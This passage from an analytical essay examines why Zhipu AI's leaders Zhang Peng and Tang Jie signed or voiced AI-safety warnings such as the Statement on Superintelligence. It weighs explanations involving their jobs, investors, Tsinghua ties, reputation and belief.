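| October 2025 | Zhang | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence | 4 |
| July 2026 | Tang | Made "extreme safety governance" a company priority | 1 |
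| November 2026 | Tang | Warned of new risks to human oversight | 2 |
| November 2026 | Zhang | Wanted superintelligence and superalignment to advance together | 1 |

Three of the four entries from before the listing are signatures on texts that other people organised, while all the later ones are Zhang's and Tang's own words. This may be why both men seem much milder after the listing. Zhang's own words were already mild in September 2025, more than three months before it. If anything, he and Tang now mention safety a little more when they speak for themselves. The institute still counted Zhang's signature in its July 2026 index, so he hasn't withdrawn it.

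The Xueqiu interview is probably from 2026 too, because Zhang seems to describe American TikTok users' move to a Chinese app in January 2025 as happening "last year". The interviewer asked him about jobs and the relationship between people and AI. Zhang said people didn't yet know how to live with AI harmoniously, but had come through earlier upheavals and would adapt again. AI "may not be an absolute crisis", he said, and might even speed up human evolution. This would reassure a potential shareholder, and nothing in it suggests that he had called for a prohibition, though he may have been talking only about jobs.

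Tang's July letter may also have been meant for investors. He wrote it two days after Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares, when some early shareholders had just become free to sell theirs. *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (AI商业评论, 2026) called it a typical message to the capital markets, meant to make people value Zhipu for its chance of reaching AGI instead of this year's profit. The safety part still has substance, because Tang singled out research into how models reach their decisions, which would be useful for controlling them.

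### What the case does to the three explanations

The role explanation fails in its strict form, because a sitting chief executive signed at level 4 twice and kept his job. Zhipu's chairman and a founder presumably tolerated this. Tang has a professorship to speak from, so on this explanation he should be bolder than Zhang. His November warning about self-improving AI, reported by Levi Li, was plainer than anything Zhang has said in his own words. But the Future of Life Institute names only Zhang from Zhipu as a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, so Zhang signed the more demanding text despite having the more exposed job.

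A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. Zhang has signed as an individual, while Zhipu's corporate communications don't mention extreme risk. The job may discourage chief executives from discussing extinction in speeches and company announcements but still allow them to sign statements that others publish.

Zhang signed in October 2025 despite his company's commercial exposure. Zhipu was then preparing to sell shares, and the listing went ahead less than three months later. The company still depends heavily on investors, having lost 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million in the first half of 2026. It has raised money three times since January, about HK$75.5 billion in all, and his signature hasn't visibly made that harder.

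This doesn't prove that warnings are harmless. Investors may not have noticed one name among tens of thousands on an English-language petition, and talk of slowing down may hurt share prices. Zhipu announced its third fundraising on 12 September 2026, the same day that Dario Amodei asked leading laboratories to slow down. Two days later, Yicai reported in a headline that shares in Hong Kong's two big AI model companies had fallen sharply, and blamed both new fundraising and signals of a slowdown from foreign AI leaders. A large sale of new shares would push the price down anyway, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed. Still, a chief executive who read that headline would have a reason not to give another warning.

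Institutional cover fits best, because it is the only one of the three that predicts a company head with a university behind him will speak. Zhang Peng signed his first statement in Beijing beside three Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhipu's leaders also seem to have some freedom on unsettled policy. In July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, Tang argued in public that security comes from openness, as Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported. (Openness also suits a company whose foreign sales are growing.)

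But Tsinghua ties aren't enough to make someone speak. Yang Zhilin taught there while running Moonshot, and he argues against letting fear stop progress. Li Hang signed the red lines as an employee of ByteDance, which has no university backing. Tsinghua may have given Zhang acquaintances more than protection. He knew people who worried about AI and were drafting statements, so he was more likely to hear the arguments and be invited to sign. An outsider couldn't tell whether acquaintances or protection made the difference.

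### Other reasons to sign

The simplest explanation is that Zhang believes what he signed. He signed two strong texts 19 months apart, for different organisers, and the second went further than anything the heads of the main American laboratories would sign. The Future of Life Institute also credits him and Tang with accepting the need to prepare for existential risks, though it quotes neither. But Zhang hasn't published the framework his company promised in Seoul, which is the step most clearly within his power. DeepSeek has published a summary of its own policy, even though its founder doesn't discuss such risks.

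Zhang may have signed to improve Zhipu's reputation abroad. Zhipu's foreign revenue was starting to grow in September 2025, and three months earlier OpenAI had described the company as an extension of Beijing's efforts to spread Chinese AI. Approval from a Western safety campaign could help. Yet a company that signs for its reputation would normally tell people, and Zhipu's communications don't mention extreme risk. The framework Zhipu lacks would also impress foreign customers and regulators more than a signature.

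He could also have had a competitive motive. Zhang told Xueqiu that American companies concentrate on reaching the frontier, while China concentrates on spreading technology that already works. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would affect American companies first. This motive was more convincing in 2025 than it is today, because Zhipu is now spending about HK$23.5 billion on its next model, self-training and the computing power for them.

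Or Zhang may have signed because doing so carried little risk and no obligation. The statement called for government action and required nothing of Zhipu, whereas the Seoul promise required work and remains unfulfilled. That is consistent with someone who signs when it has no consequences for him. But if signing was safe for Zhang, it should have been safe for Robin Li and Yang Zhilin too, and fear of the consequences can't explain why they didn't sign. Either signing would have exposed them to consequences that Zhang's connections spared him, or they didn't agree with the text, or nobody asked them.
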